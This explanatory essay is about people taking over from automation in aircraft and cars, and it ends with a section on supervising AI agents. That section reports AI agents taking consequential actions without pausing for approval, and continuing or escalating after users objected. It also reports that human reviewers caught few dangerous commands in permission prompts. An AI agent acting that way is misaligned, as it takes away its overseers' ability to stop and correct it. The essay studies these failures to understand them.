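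The displays made a correct diagnosis harder. No message indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The pilot flying later said, "I have the impression we have speed," reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The flight director's cues disappeared and reappeared several times. From 2:10:47 they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and the BEA thought the pilot flying probably tried to follow them.

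The stall warning became misleading. It depended on measurements of the angle at which the wing met the air, and when the computers rejected these as invalid, the warning stopped even though the stall was getting deeper. At about 2:12:17 the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, which made the measurements valid again and brought the warning back. The warning later returned twice after he had pulled the nose up, so the crew could not have learned a consistent rule from it. They may also have stopped hearing it as a separate signal, because another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

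The crew also did not have an up-to-date understanding of the flight's state. They noticed that the autopilot had disconnected before they noticed the false airspeed readings, so they had to work backwards to the cause. A pilot on this type of aircraft cannot easily see what the other is doing with the sidestick, and at night in cloud they could not see the horizon. The pilot monitoring read out messages, noticed the climb, asked for a descent and then went back to looking for the fault. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning or the shaking that followed it.

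The captain returned 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the copilots told him they had lost control and had tried everything. He had missed the whole sequence and would have had to question them about it while the aircraft was falling. The manual operators Bainbridge described came in early to learn the state of the process before taking over, but the captain had less than three minutes before impact.

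Recorders preserve what pilots said and did but not what they noticed or believed, so the BEA's explanations of the pilots' thinking are mostly informed guesses. Investigators also cannot rerun the flight with one cause removed, but they could compare the crew with others that had met the same fault.

### Crews who kept control

Using data from five airlines, the BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which an Airbus A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. The longest continuous loss of valid speed lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on Flight 447's left-hand display. Every aircraft nevertheless stayed within its safe limits.

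These crews were no better at diagnosis than the crew of Flight 447. Four of the 13 did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and there was no sign in the recordings or crew accounts that anyone carried out the procedure for it. In a wider comparison of 17 crews' statements, many pilots said the stall warning had surprised them, and they tended to think it was wrong. The crew of Flight 447 were therefore not unusual in missing the procedure or doubting the warning.

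Most of the other pilots handled the aircraft differently, keeping roughly the cruise attitude or descending. Only one stall warning among the 13 cases followed a distinct control movement. Five crews descended deliberately after a warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. A crew can evidently survive this failure without understanding it, as long as they leave a stable aircraft mostly alone or lower its nose when the stall warning sounds.

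A TAM flight in November 2003 came closer to disaster. The BEA kept it separate from the 13 because it had no crew report. After ice blocked at least two probes, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. This set off the stall warning several times, and each time they responded by pushing the nose down hard. Over the four minutes this lasted, the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet. This crew also overreacted at first, so surprise alone did not determine the outcome.

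The comparison covers 15 events, including the TAM flight and the accident, and one of them (about 7%) ended in a crash. This is a very rough estimate of *p*, the chance that a takeover fails, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 32%. The BEA left out several other events for lack of information, and crews may not have reported some that ended well. Including those would lower the figure.

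### An autopilot that hid a problem, and a mode that crews misread

Unlike the crew of Flight 447, whose aircraft was still flying almost level when the autopilot disconnected, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 took over an aircraft that was already close to losing control. On 19 February 1985, their Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The remaining engines pushed the aircraft to the right. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level with the roll controls, but it could not move the rudder, which a pilot would normally use to counter the push.

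The aircraft slowed, and the autopilot had to apply more and more left roll. The captain, concentrating on the engine and the falling speed, did not use the rudder. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, that correction ended, and the aircraft rolled right and dived. The crew recovered at about 9,500 feet, after falling roughly 31,000 feet. All 274 people on board survived, though two were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

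Bainbridge had warned about this kind of masked failure two years earlier. The captain needed an earlier sign that the autopilot was approaching the limit of what it could correct. An alarm at disconnection would not have helped, because he disconnected the autopilot himself. The tilted control wheel was an earlier sign, but only someone looking for it would have noticed.

The pilots of Asiana Flight 214 misunderstood what the automation in their working aircraft would do. On 6 July 2013 their Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying, who was still training on the 777, selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then went into a "hold" mode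 in which it no longer controlled the speed, but he believed it still would.

Asiana Flight 214 had a target approach speed of 137 knots but slowed to just over 100. The crew did not try to climb away until they were less than 100 feet above the ground. The tail struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating automatic speed control and monitoring the speed poorly. It also cited as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and how inadequately Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it.

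The mode display showed the word "hold", but the three pilots in the cockpit would have had to read it, know what it meant on this aircraft and realise that it contradicted what they expected. Extra practice at moving the controls would not have taught them this, although a habit of checking the speed could have saved the flight without that knowledge. Manual practice might have encouraged the habit, but the airline discouraged such practice.

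### What the 2013 working group counted

A working group sponsored by the FAA studied how common such errors are and published its results in 2013. It reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 reports that pilots filed voluntarily, and observers' notes from more than 9,000 ordinary airline flights.

The group identified manual handling errors in more than 60% of the accidents. It also found weaknesses in how pilots handled aircraft after taking over from the automation, managed speed and height together, and understood the current modes. The Asiana 214 crash, which happened just before the group published, would have shown all three weaknesses.

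To work out from the 60% figure how dangerous a handling error is, a researcher also has to know how often the error occurs on flights that land safely. Suppose that ten of every million flights end in an accident, and that pilots made a handling error on six of the ten. If they made such errors on 10,000 of the million flights, a flight with an error would be about 150 times as likely to have an accident as one without, but if they made them on half a million flights, it would be only 1.5 times as likely.

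The observers' notes help with that problem because the flights were not chosen for having gone wrong. The notes also record pilots' successes. The group concluded that pilots frequently deal with equipment faults, bad weather and other people's mistakes before these become dangerous, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Accident files contain almost none of these successes, some of which involve taking over from automation. Observation has its own bias, since pilots may take more care when someone is watching.

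### Drivers with seconds, or less

Some of the best-documented road crashes gave the driver practically no time to take over.

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a human to react.

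The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It cited Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one some months earlier, and it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking when its system was driving. An attentive operator might well have avoided the crash, because Herzberg was in the road for several seconds. But the design did not protect against the inattention that Parasuraman's experiments had found 25 years earlier.

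Six years later, two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, almost exactly repeated the Volvo test-track event. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes both. In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a car ahead of a Ford Mustang Mach-E swerved out of the lane to avoid a stationary Honda. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March, a car ahead of another Mach-E swerved round two stopped cars. The Ford hit them at about 72 mph, killing both of their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision.

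The car's design relied mainly on the drivers to avoid this hazard. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges could otherwise trigger sudden braking. The owner's manual warned of the system's limits but did not mention this one. Automatic emergency braking can respond to stationary vehicles, but Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect it to do so with enough confidence in conditions like these, at night and at high speed.

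Recordings show that in the last five seconds before the impact, the San Antonio driver looked at the central screen, where navigation directions would have appeared, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. He looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and the last glance began about 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver-monitoring system nevertheless classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

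The system classified a driver as distracted only after they had looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore alternate 4.8 seconds of looking away with 0.2-second glances at the road, watching it 4% of the time, without triggering an alert. At 74.7 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away. The system might detect long distractions, such as watching a film, but not repeated short ones, such as checking a map.

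The NTSB found a different gap in Philadelphia, where the monitoring system could not tell a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. The driver had also drunk alcohol and was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Newsday reported in March 2026 that prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence and that the case had no trial date. She would probably have been a danger in any car, so this crash is weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio. It does illustrate that the drivers supervising these systems will sometimes be impaired.

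The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond, and it attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. That judgement fits the record of where the San Antonio driver was looking, though nobody can observe overreliance directly. Drivers also look at navigation screens when driving by hand, and some hit stopped cars while doing so. To learn whether BlueCruise made the San Antonio crash more likely, researchers would need to know how often drivers look away for as long without it.

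Three students died on 29 March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier in Anhui province, China. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with its motorway assistance on, towards roadworks that closed its lane. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned the driver of an obstacle and began to slow only a few seconds before impact. The driver took over about a second after the warning, braking and steering, and the car hit the barrier one to three seconds later. The last speed that Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h. Investigators would need to check Xiaomi's figures against the car's data.

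On that timeline, the time budget was two to four seconds, compared with the seven that experimenters commonly allow. A car braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, needs about four seconds to stop from 116 km/h, so even a driver who braked fully at the alert could barely have stopped in time. Someone who had been watching the road might have seen the roadworks earlier. But a driver who acts within a second of the alert has responded faster than the average participant in almost any simulator study, so a slow takeover is a poor explanation for this crash.

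The Uber operator took hold of the steering a fraction of a second before hitting Herzberg, so she and the Xiaomi driver were both in control at impact. A record of that moment alone would make both crashes look manual.

### What accident files leave out

In San Antonio, the driver of the car ahead of the Ford saw the stationary Honda and steered round it. Investigators know this only because the Ford then crashed. If the Ford's driver had looked up and done the same, investigators would have no record of either manoeuvre. Even a perfect investigation of every crash would therefore give only the number of failed takeovers, and calculating *p* also requires the number of successful ones.

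Some failed takeovers are also missing from crash data. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when the driver described it on an online forum that company staff monitored. The module meant to store the car's sensor data had recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. The NTSB concluded that the US regulator's data on crashes with partial automation are probably incomplete, because carmakers differ in how they learn of crashes and how many they report. A manufacturer whose cars send back more data may therefore appear to have more crashes than one that learns of them only by chance.

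Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge its causes. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people found the ending of a series of events more predictable if they already knew it. An investigator knows that Flight 447 was stalling, so the crew's failure to respond to 54 seconds of "stall" warnings seems inexplicable. But the pilots had heard two brief warnings a few seconds after the autopilot disconnected without explanation, and earlier crews in the same position had also doubted such warnings. Human error is an especially tempting explanation because the people at the controls acted last, and an investigator can nearly always find something they could have done differently.

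The first of the six events in the BEA's summary of the causes is the disagreement between the measured speeds, and the other five are things the crew did or failed to do. The bureau does not assign blame, and its safety recommendations also covered training, cockpit design and oversight. French courts, which do assign blame, reached two opposite conclusions about Air France and Airbus. In 2023 a court found that both companies had made mistakes, but acquitted them of manslaughter because nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash.

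At that trial, prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they then appealed. In November 2025 they requested convictions, as Bir reported in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), so the conviction may not be final.

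The appeal court's phrase goes further than the technical evidence, since other crews with the same probes and similar training kept their aircraft under control. But the lower court's doubts about causation are hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, in which missing training and unhelpful displays made each of the crew's errors more likely. The two courts and the investigators largely agreed about what had happened but differed over which factors to call causes, a question that flight recorder data cannot settle.

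Hindsight can distort judgements of companies too. AP reported that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002 and did not replace it until after the crash. But in the known cases on these aircraft before June 2009, the crews had regained control and landed safely, which may have made the fault look like one that pilots could be relied on to handle.

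## Rules, training and designs meant to keep people able to take over

The San Antonio driver looked at the road for less than half a second of the last five seconds before the crash, yet his car's monitoring system still classified him as attentive. A stricter monitor is an obvious remedy. Others change how the person and the machine divide the work, keep the person in practice, or remove the need for a quick takeover.

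### Cameras that watch the driver

A typical driver-monitoring system points a camera at the driver's face, estimates where the eyes or head are turned, and gives an alert when the driver has looked away for too long. If the driver doesn't respond, the car adds alerts, such as a sound or a pulse of the brakes, and may finally slow down. Since July 2026, EU safety rules have required a distraction warning in every newly registered car, even one with no automation. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come after no more than 3.5 seconds of looking away.

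IIHS tried to push carmakers further by rating how well their Level 2 systems guard against inattention. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) describes the tests. Engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, had the driver look down, and had the driver let go of the wheel. In hands-free cars, the driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone. The table gives the deadlines for the car's response and how far it would travel in that time at 70 mph.

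| Time since the driver stopped paying attention | What the car must have done | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Begun two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light | about 310 m |
| 20 seconds | Added a third kind or begun to slow down | about 630 m |
| 35 seconds | Begun to slow down | about 1,100 m |

Of the 14 partial automation systems IIHS rated, one was "acceptable" (Lexus's Teammate), two were "marginal" and 11 were "poor". Seven did not give two kinds of alert even within 15 seconds. The rated software is now fairly old, and IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* still listed only these 14 systems in January 2026.

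IIHS rated Ford's BlueCruise poor overall, but the system met every requirement for alerts, and no other maker's system scored higher on driver monitoring. IIHS published those scores nine days after the second fatal BlueCruise crash. The San Antonio driver would not have broken the ten-second limit, because he kept glancing back at the road. A monitor could catch this pattern by adding up the time spent looking away over, say, the last 20 seconds. But it would also alert drivers more often for checking their mirrors or speedometer, and people tend to ignore alarms that are often wrong.

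Some safeguards create their own takeover problem. Volvo's Pilot Assist switched off without an alert when the driver unbuckled the seat belt. The BMW system and one of Nissan's did the same when the driver disabled a key safety feature. In each case the driver might not have realised that they now had to steer.

Even a perfect camera would show only where the driver is looking, and most of the Volvo test-track drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road just before the crash. Monitoring might have helped them earlier in the drive, when most paid little attention to the road. Cameras should also be harder to fool than wheel sensors, whose warnings drivers learn to stop by nudging the wheel. But the IIHS tests measure how a car responds to staged inattention, not whether people in better-rated cars understand the system better or crash less.

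### Steering that accepts the driver's input

IIHS also checks whether a system lets the driver share in the driving. The system has to require the driver to initiate or confirm each lane change. It also has to keep steering assistance on when the driver makes small adjustments within the lane, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. Without it, a driver who moves over to give a lorry more room loses the assistance and may have to switch it back on.

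IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stopped steering. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one, their car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. In another, the pickup and trailer had been weaving.

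Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. They were also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer away from it. Most owners thought their system was cooperative whether or not it was, so a correct understanding of the design does not explain the difference. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that people become reluctant to steer when they have to reactivate the system repeatedly.

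The survey cannot show that these owners would act as they said, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in ways unrelated to steering. The groups are balanced on one likely confounder, because each included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel.

Carmakers have started to advertise the idea. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, praised a Level 2 system that lets drivers nudge the car through situations that other systems would handle poorly.

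### Sharing control or handing it back and forth

Some researchers want the driver to steer all the time, with the automation's help. In haptic shared control, motors apply small forces to the steering wheel or accelerator, so the driver can feel the automation's input and follow it or push against it. The alternative is traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns driving. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated the choice in front of students for ten years, then published both sides in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022).

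Abbink argued that the driver and the automation should share control as long as the driver is responsible for dealing with failures. A driver who feels the steering continuously should notice when the automation goes wrong, stay aware of the road and stay in practice. His main evidence was a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed on the road, while all those using ordinary automation drove off it.

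De Winter replied that the benefits in normal driving are tiny. On a narrow road, drivers with shared steering were on average 7.4 cm from the lane centre, compared with 8.7 cm when steering alone. They also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which cancelled some of the safety benefit. Forces too weak to feel may leave drivers unsure whether the system is on, and strong ones are annoying when the system steers differently from what the driver intends.

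He also thought that keeping a person involved preserves human error. In a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a car had to swerve to avoid a pedestrian, but the automation sometimes steered towards oncoming traffic instead. De Winter used the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 such emergencies if the automation chose correctly 99% of the time.

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
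|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver with weak guidance | 228 |

Automation alone did best even when it was wrong 25% of the time. Guidance strong enough to help a slow driver is also hard to overpower when it is wrong.

The 99% figure is an assumption, and the two experiments test different tasks. In the emergency swerve, the automation has to work correctly for a second or two, and nobody has to supervise it. In the failure before the curve, the driver has been relying on the automation for some time. Shared control could therefore be better for long stretches of imperfect automation, and automatic control for brief emergency maneuvers.

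Petermeijer reached a similar compromise, in which the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are. Traded control suits simple roads, where the car can ask for help early or stop safely by itself, while shared control suits places where nobody can predict how much time a driver will have, such as many city streets. He had compared the two on a test track, where the car drove too close to a parked one. Drivers preferred being able to correct the car without switching it off, even though they felt it push back.

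He also noted that little evidence supports the claim that a physically involved driver stays mentally involved. A person can keep both hands on the wheel and think about something else. In the Volvo experiment, requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to crashes, though the car was steering itself rather than sharing the steering with them.

### The person drives and the computer backs up

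The problems Bainbridge described arise when a person has to monitor a machine that does the work. If the person did the work and a computer monitored, the person would stay in practice and boredom would not weaken the monitoring. Automatic emergency braking already works this way. It acts only at the last moment, so hardly anyone relies on it for ordinary driving.

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested a more ambitious version with 91 students in a desktop simulator. Some supervised an automated car, with or without a hand on the wheel, and others drove without help. The rest drove with a backup that took over the steering and slowed the car when an eye tracker showed they were distracted. For half of this last group, the backup acted only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. Everyone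 did a distracting memory task on a laptop.

Each drive lasted less than three minutes. A fallen tree appeared about five seconds ahead of the car, and a minute later a stalled motorcycle appeared about two seconds ahead. The automation did not detect either obstacle.

Supervising drivers looked away 75% of the time. Drivers with a backup looked away 54% of the time, about the same as those driving without help. Supervisors did not respond to 16 of the 52 obstacles they met, while the researchers saw drivers with a backup make no attempt to avoid 3 of 102.

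The backup drivers nevertheless hit 45 of those 102 obstacles, while the 12 people driving without automation hit none of 24. Cabrall and colleagues attributed 18 of the collisions to malfunctions. In another 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the computer.

A programming mistake probably made this worse. The backup should have returned control after the driver looked at the screen for two seconds, but it waited for four. A distracted driver who looked up when the motorcycle appeared could reach the motorcycle before the car gave back the steering. The concept kept people more attentive, but the prototype failed at returning control. Handovers are as much a problem when a computer gives up control as when a person does. A fair test would need a backup that gives back control as soon as the driver acts, a longer drive and a better simulator.

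Cabrall and colleagues also hid the backup from some drivers, reasoning that people cannot rely too much on something they do not know about. Those drivers were no less distracted than the ones who could see when it was on. A carmaker probably could not keep such a backup secret for long, because owners would notice the car steering itself.

Among the supervisors, drivers with a hand on the wheel failed to respond to 4 of 26 obstacles, and those with their hands off failed to respond to 12 of 26. All of the difference came from the fallen tree, the first surprise. This is a better result for hands-on driving than Volvo's, but it comes from students in a simulator whose handling felt "slippery", and responding does not guarantee avoiding a crash.

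### Practice for pilots

Airlines can order their pilots to practise, as Bainbridge suggested companies should. In January 2013, after flight data showed an increase in handling errors, the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to promote hand-flying when appropriate. Its 2022 guidance on flight-path management treats hand-flying, monitoring and use of automation as related skills, and advises airlines to cover all three in their policies and training.

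Pilots who had recently flown more by hand flew more precisely, which supports this advice. But nobody has shown that the advice changed what pilots do. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not in a good position to know how often airline pilots flew by hand. Flight recorders log when the autopilot is on, so airlines could measure this before and after a change of policy.

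Hand-flying on ordinary flights adds to both pilots' workload, so crews do it mainly on quiet approaches in good weather. This practice cannot prepare them for a takeover at cruising altitude like the one on Air France 447.

Simulators can fill that gap. Since March 2019, the FAA has required US airlines to train pilots in a simulator to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, among other exercises. Earlier training often ended at the first stall warning. FAA guidance also tells pilots to lower the nose first in a stall. Older training often stressed adding power and losing as little height as possible, which can keep a stalled aircraft stalled.

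A pilot may know a procedure and still fail to use it when surprised, as Landman found in an experiment. In a later simulator study, Landman and colleagues gave some pilots varied, unpredictable practice and others a predictable routine, and the pilots with varied practice coped better with an unexpected problem. The study was small and tested pilots soon after training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. It also doesn't show how an airline could keep surprising crews who return to the same simulator every year.

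Drivers get almost no such training after they pass their test, and some of the Volvo drivers crashed even after being taught the system's limits.

### More time, and a car that stops by itself

Training helps little if a person has only seconds to take over, so regulators of Level 3 cars have concentrated on how much time drivers get. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorway-type roads without the driver watching. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and since 2023 has allowed up to 130 km/h.

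The regulation requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive. When the car can't continue, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, and stops any film or game on its own screens. It keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't take over, the car may begin an automatic stop, called a minimum risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. During the stop, it brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and turns on the hazard lights. In a severe failure it may begin the stop immediately, and if a collision is imminent it has to brake or swerve by itself.

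The automatic stop deals with the slow tail of takeover times, including drivers who have fallen asleep or ill. The cost is distance. A car travelling at speed *v* that waits for a time *T* and then brakes at a rate *a* needs

*distance = v × T + v² / (2a)*

If the car waits ten seconds for the driver to take over and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 200 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 520 metres from 130 km/h. Cars often can't detect a hazard that far ahead, so at higher speeds the car has to handle more emergencies itself, and the driver becomes less important as a backup.

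Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous because following drivers may not expect it. Too few people have used Level 3 cars for crash statistics to show yet whether this risk is smaller than the one it replaces.

Level 4 cars never ask a passenger to take over. Waymo's robotaxis carry no driver, and when a car is unsure how to proceed, it can ask the company's staff, who answer its questions but do not steer it. Nobody has to take over within seconds, but the cars still depend on people for some of the cases they find difficult, a problem Bainbridge described in earlier automation. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. The cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked staff for confirmation. Waymo said that so many cars asked at once that answers were delayed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

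### Why carmakers are dropping Level 3

Mercedes-Benz met the international requirements for Level 3 in December 2021 and began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The system worked at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic, and later at up to 95 km/h. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that in the United States it worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Owners paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year.

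In early 2026, Mercedes left its Level 3 system out of the updated S-Class, citing weak demand and high production costs. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, later conceded that the system had come too early. BMW planned to drop its own system, which worked at up to 60 km/h, when it updated the 7 Series that spring. According to DonanımHaber's *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, that system had cost buyers €6,000, and its Level 2 replacement was expected to cost about €1,450. The replacement lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and approve a lane change by looking in the appropriate direction. According to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news item that relies on other reports, Stellantis shelved a Level 3 system before it reached customers.

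Cost, demand and the carmaker's liability while the system drives all contributed to BMW's and Mercedes's decisions to pause Level 3. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* also cites the difficulty of keeping the car safe for the several seconds a driver needs to take over. The limits that made the handback manageable, such as low speeds and good weather, also made the product hard to sell. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* says few people would want to cross Germany by motorway at 95 km/h so they could read a book.

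Carmakers are still pursuing Level 3. Mercedes says it is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h and more kinds of weather, but has not announced a date. General Motors said in October 2025 that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028. In the meantime, Mercedes's main product will be a Level 2 system that also changes lanes, turns and responds to traffic lights in cities. The company bears less legal risk than it would with Level 3, and the driver has to watch a system that works almost everywhere, in traffic that often leaves little time to correct it.

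### One pilot at the controls

Airliners have a second pilot who can take over, a safeguard that cars lack. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly the cruise with the automation on while the other slept, so that airlines could use fewer pilots on long routes.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether having one pilot on duty could be as safe as having two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on studies that included a large survey, industry interviews and two experiments in airliner simulators.

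European guidance already lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by a 20-minute recovery period before they may take control. One proposal would leave a single pilot alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. Research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, whereas Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected.

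The simulator experiment on sleep found no effect of grogginess on how crews performed after an emergency ended a period of one pilot flying alone, but few pilots took part. Crews reported difficulty working together again, partly because the sleeping pilot had been out of the loop for so long. In the other experiment, most participants struggled to follow a rule that the woken pilot should wait before joining in. Some thought the rule unrealistic, especially for a captain, who remains responsible for the aircraft.

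EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Its concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet. The conclusion reflects a lack of proof rather than a measured increase in accidents. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work.

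The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further and argues that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, and no experiment could establish that claim for every future cockpit. Its claim that automation can add protection for two pilots is easier to defend, and EASA also favours this approach. The agency wants manufacturers to develop systems that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, and to prove them in cockpits with two pilots on duty. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency originally planned to decide on reduced-crew operations by 2027.

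## How well people approve, watch and interrupt AI agents

Supervising an AI agent is easier than flying or driving in one way, because a person can usually stop the agent and leave it stopped, while a lone pilot cannot pause an aircraft in flight to think. It is harder in other ways, because agents produce more than anyone can read and their mistakes often look like good work. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which edit software, run commands and test the results. Software work made up nearly half of the agent actions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

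### An agent can wait

Bainbridge wanted a process to shut itself down wherever that was simple and cheap. A coding agent that stops to ask a question comes close to this, because it can wait an hour and lose only time, whereas a Level 3 car keeps moving while it waits for its driver.

People can also undo much of what an agent does, for instance by restoring an earlier version of a file. Anthropic examined about a million tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The figure is rough, because Claude classified the calls and could not see the customers' wider systems. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls would still take about eight irreversible actions. A reversible mistake can also do lasting harm if nobody notices it in time.

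The chance to stop an agent is useful only if it comes before the action that matters. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported incidents, describes agents that completed consequential actions faster than anyone could react, and others that never paused for approval.

In 25 of 42 incidents where people failed to stop an agent with relatively little autonomy, the agent continued or went further after the user objected. Pressing the brake normally switches off a car's driving automation, but a typed objection is another instruction the agent has to interpret. These incidents came to light because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often objections work.

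### Approving one command after another

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command. Each prompt resembles a takeover request with no time limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts.

That figure alone does not show that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. To measure how well people review, a researcher has to know which commands they should have rejected.

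Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%, 95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

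The decline resembles a vigilance decrement, but its cause is unclear because Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected safe commands. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands throughout, their sensitivity, *d′*, fell from about 0.93 to 0.24, so by the end they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected fewer safe commands over time, their sensitivity fell less. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the effect of repeated prompts.

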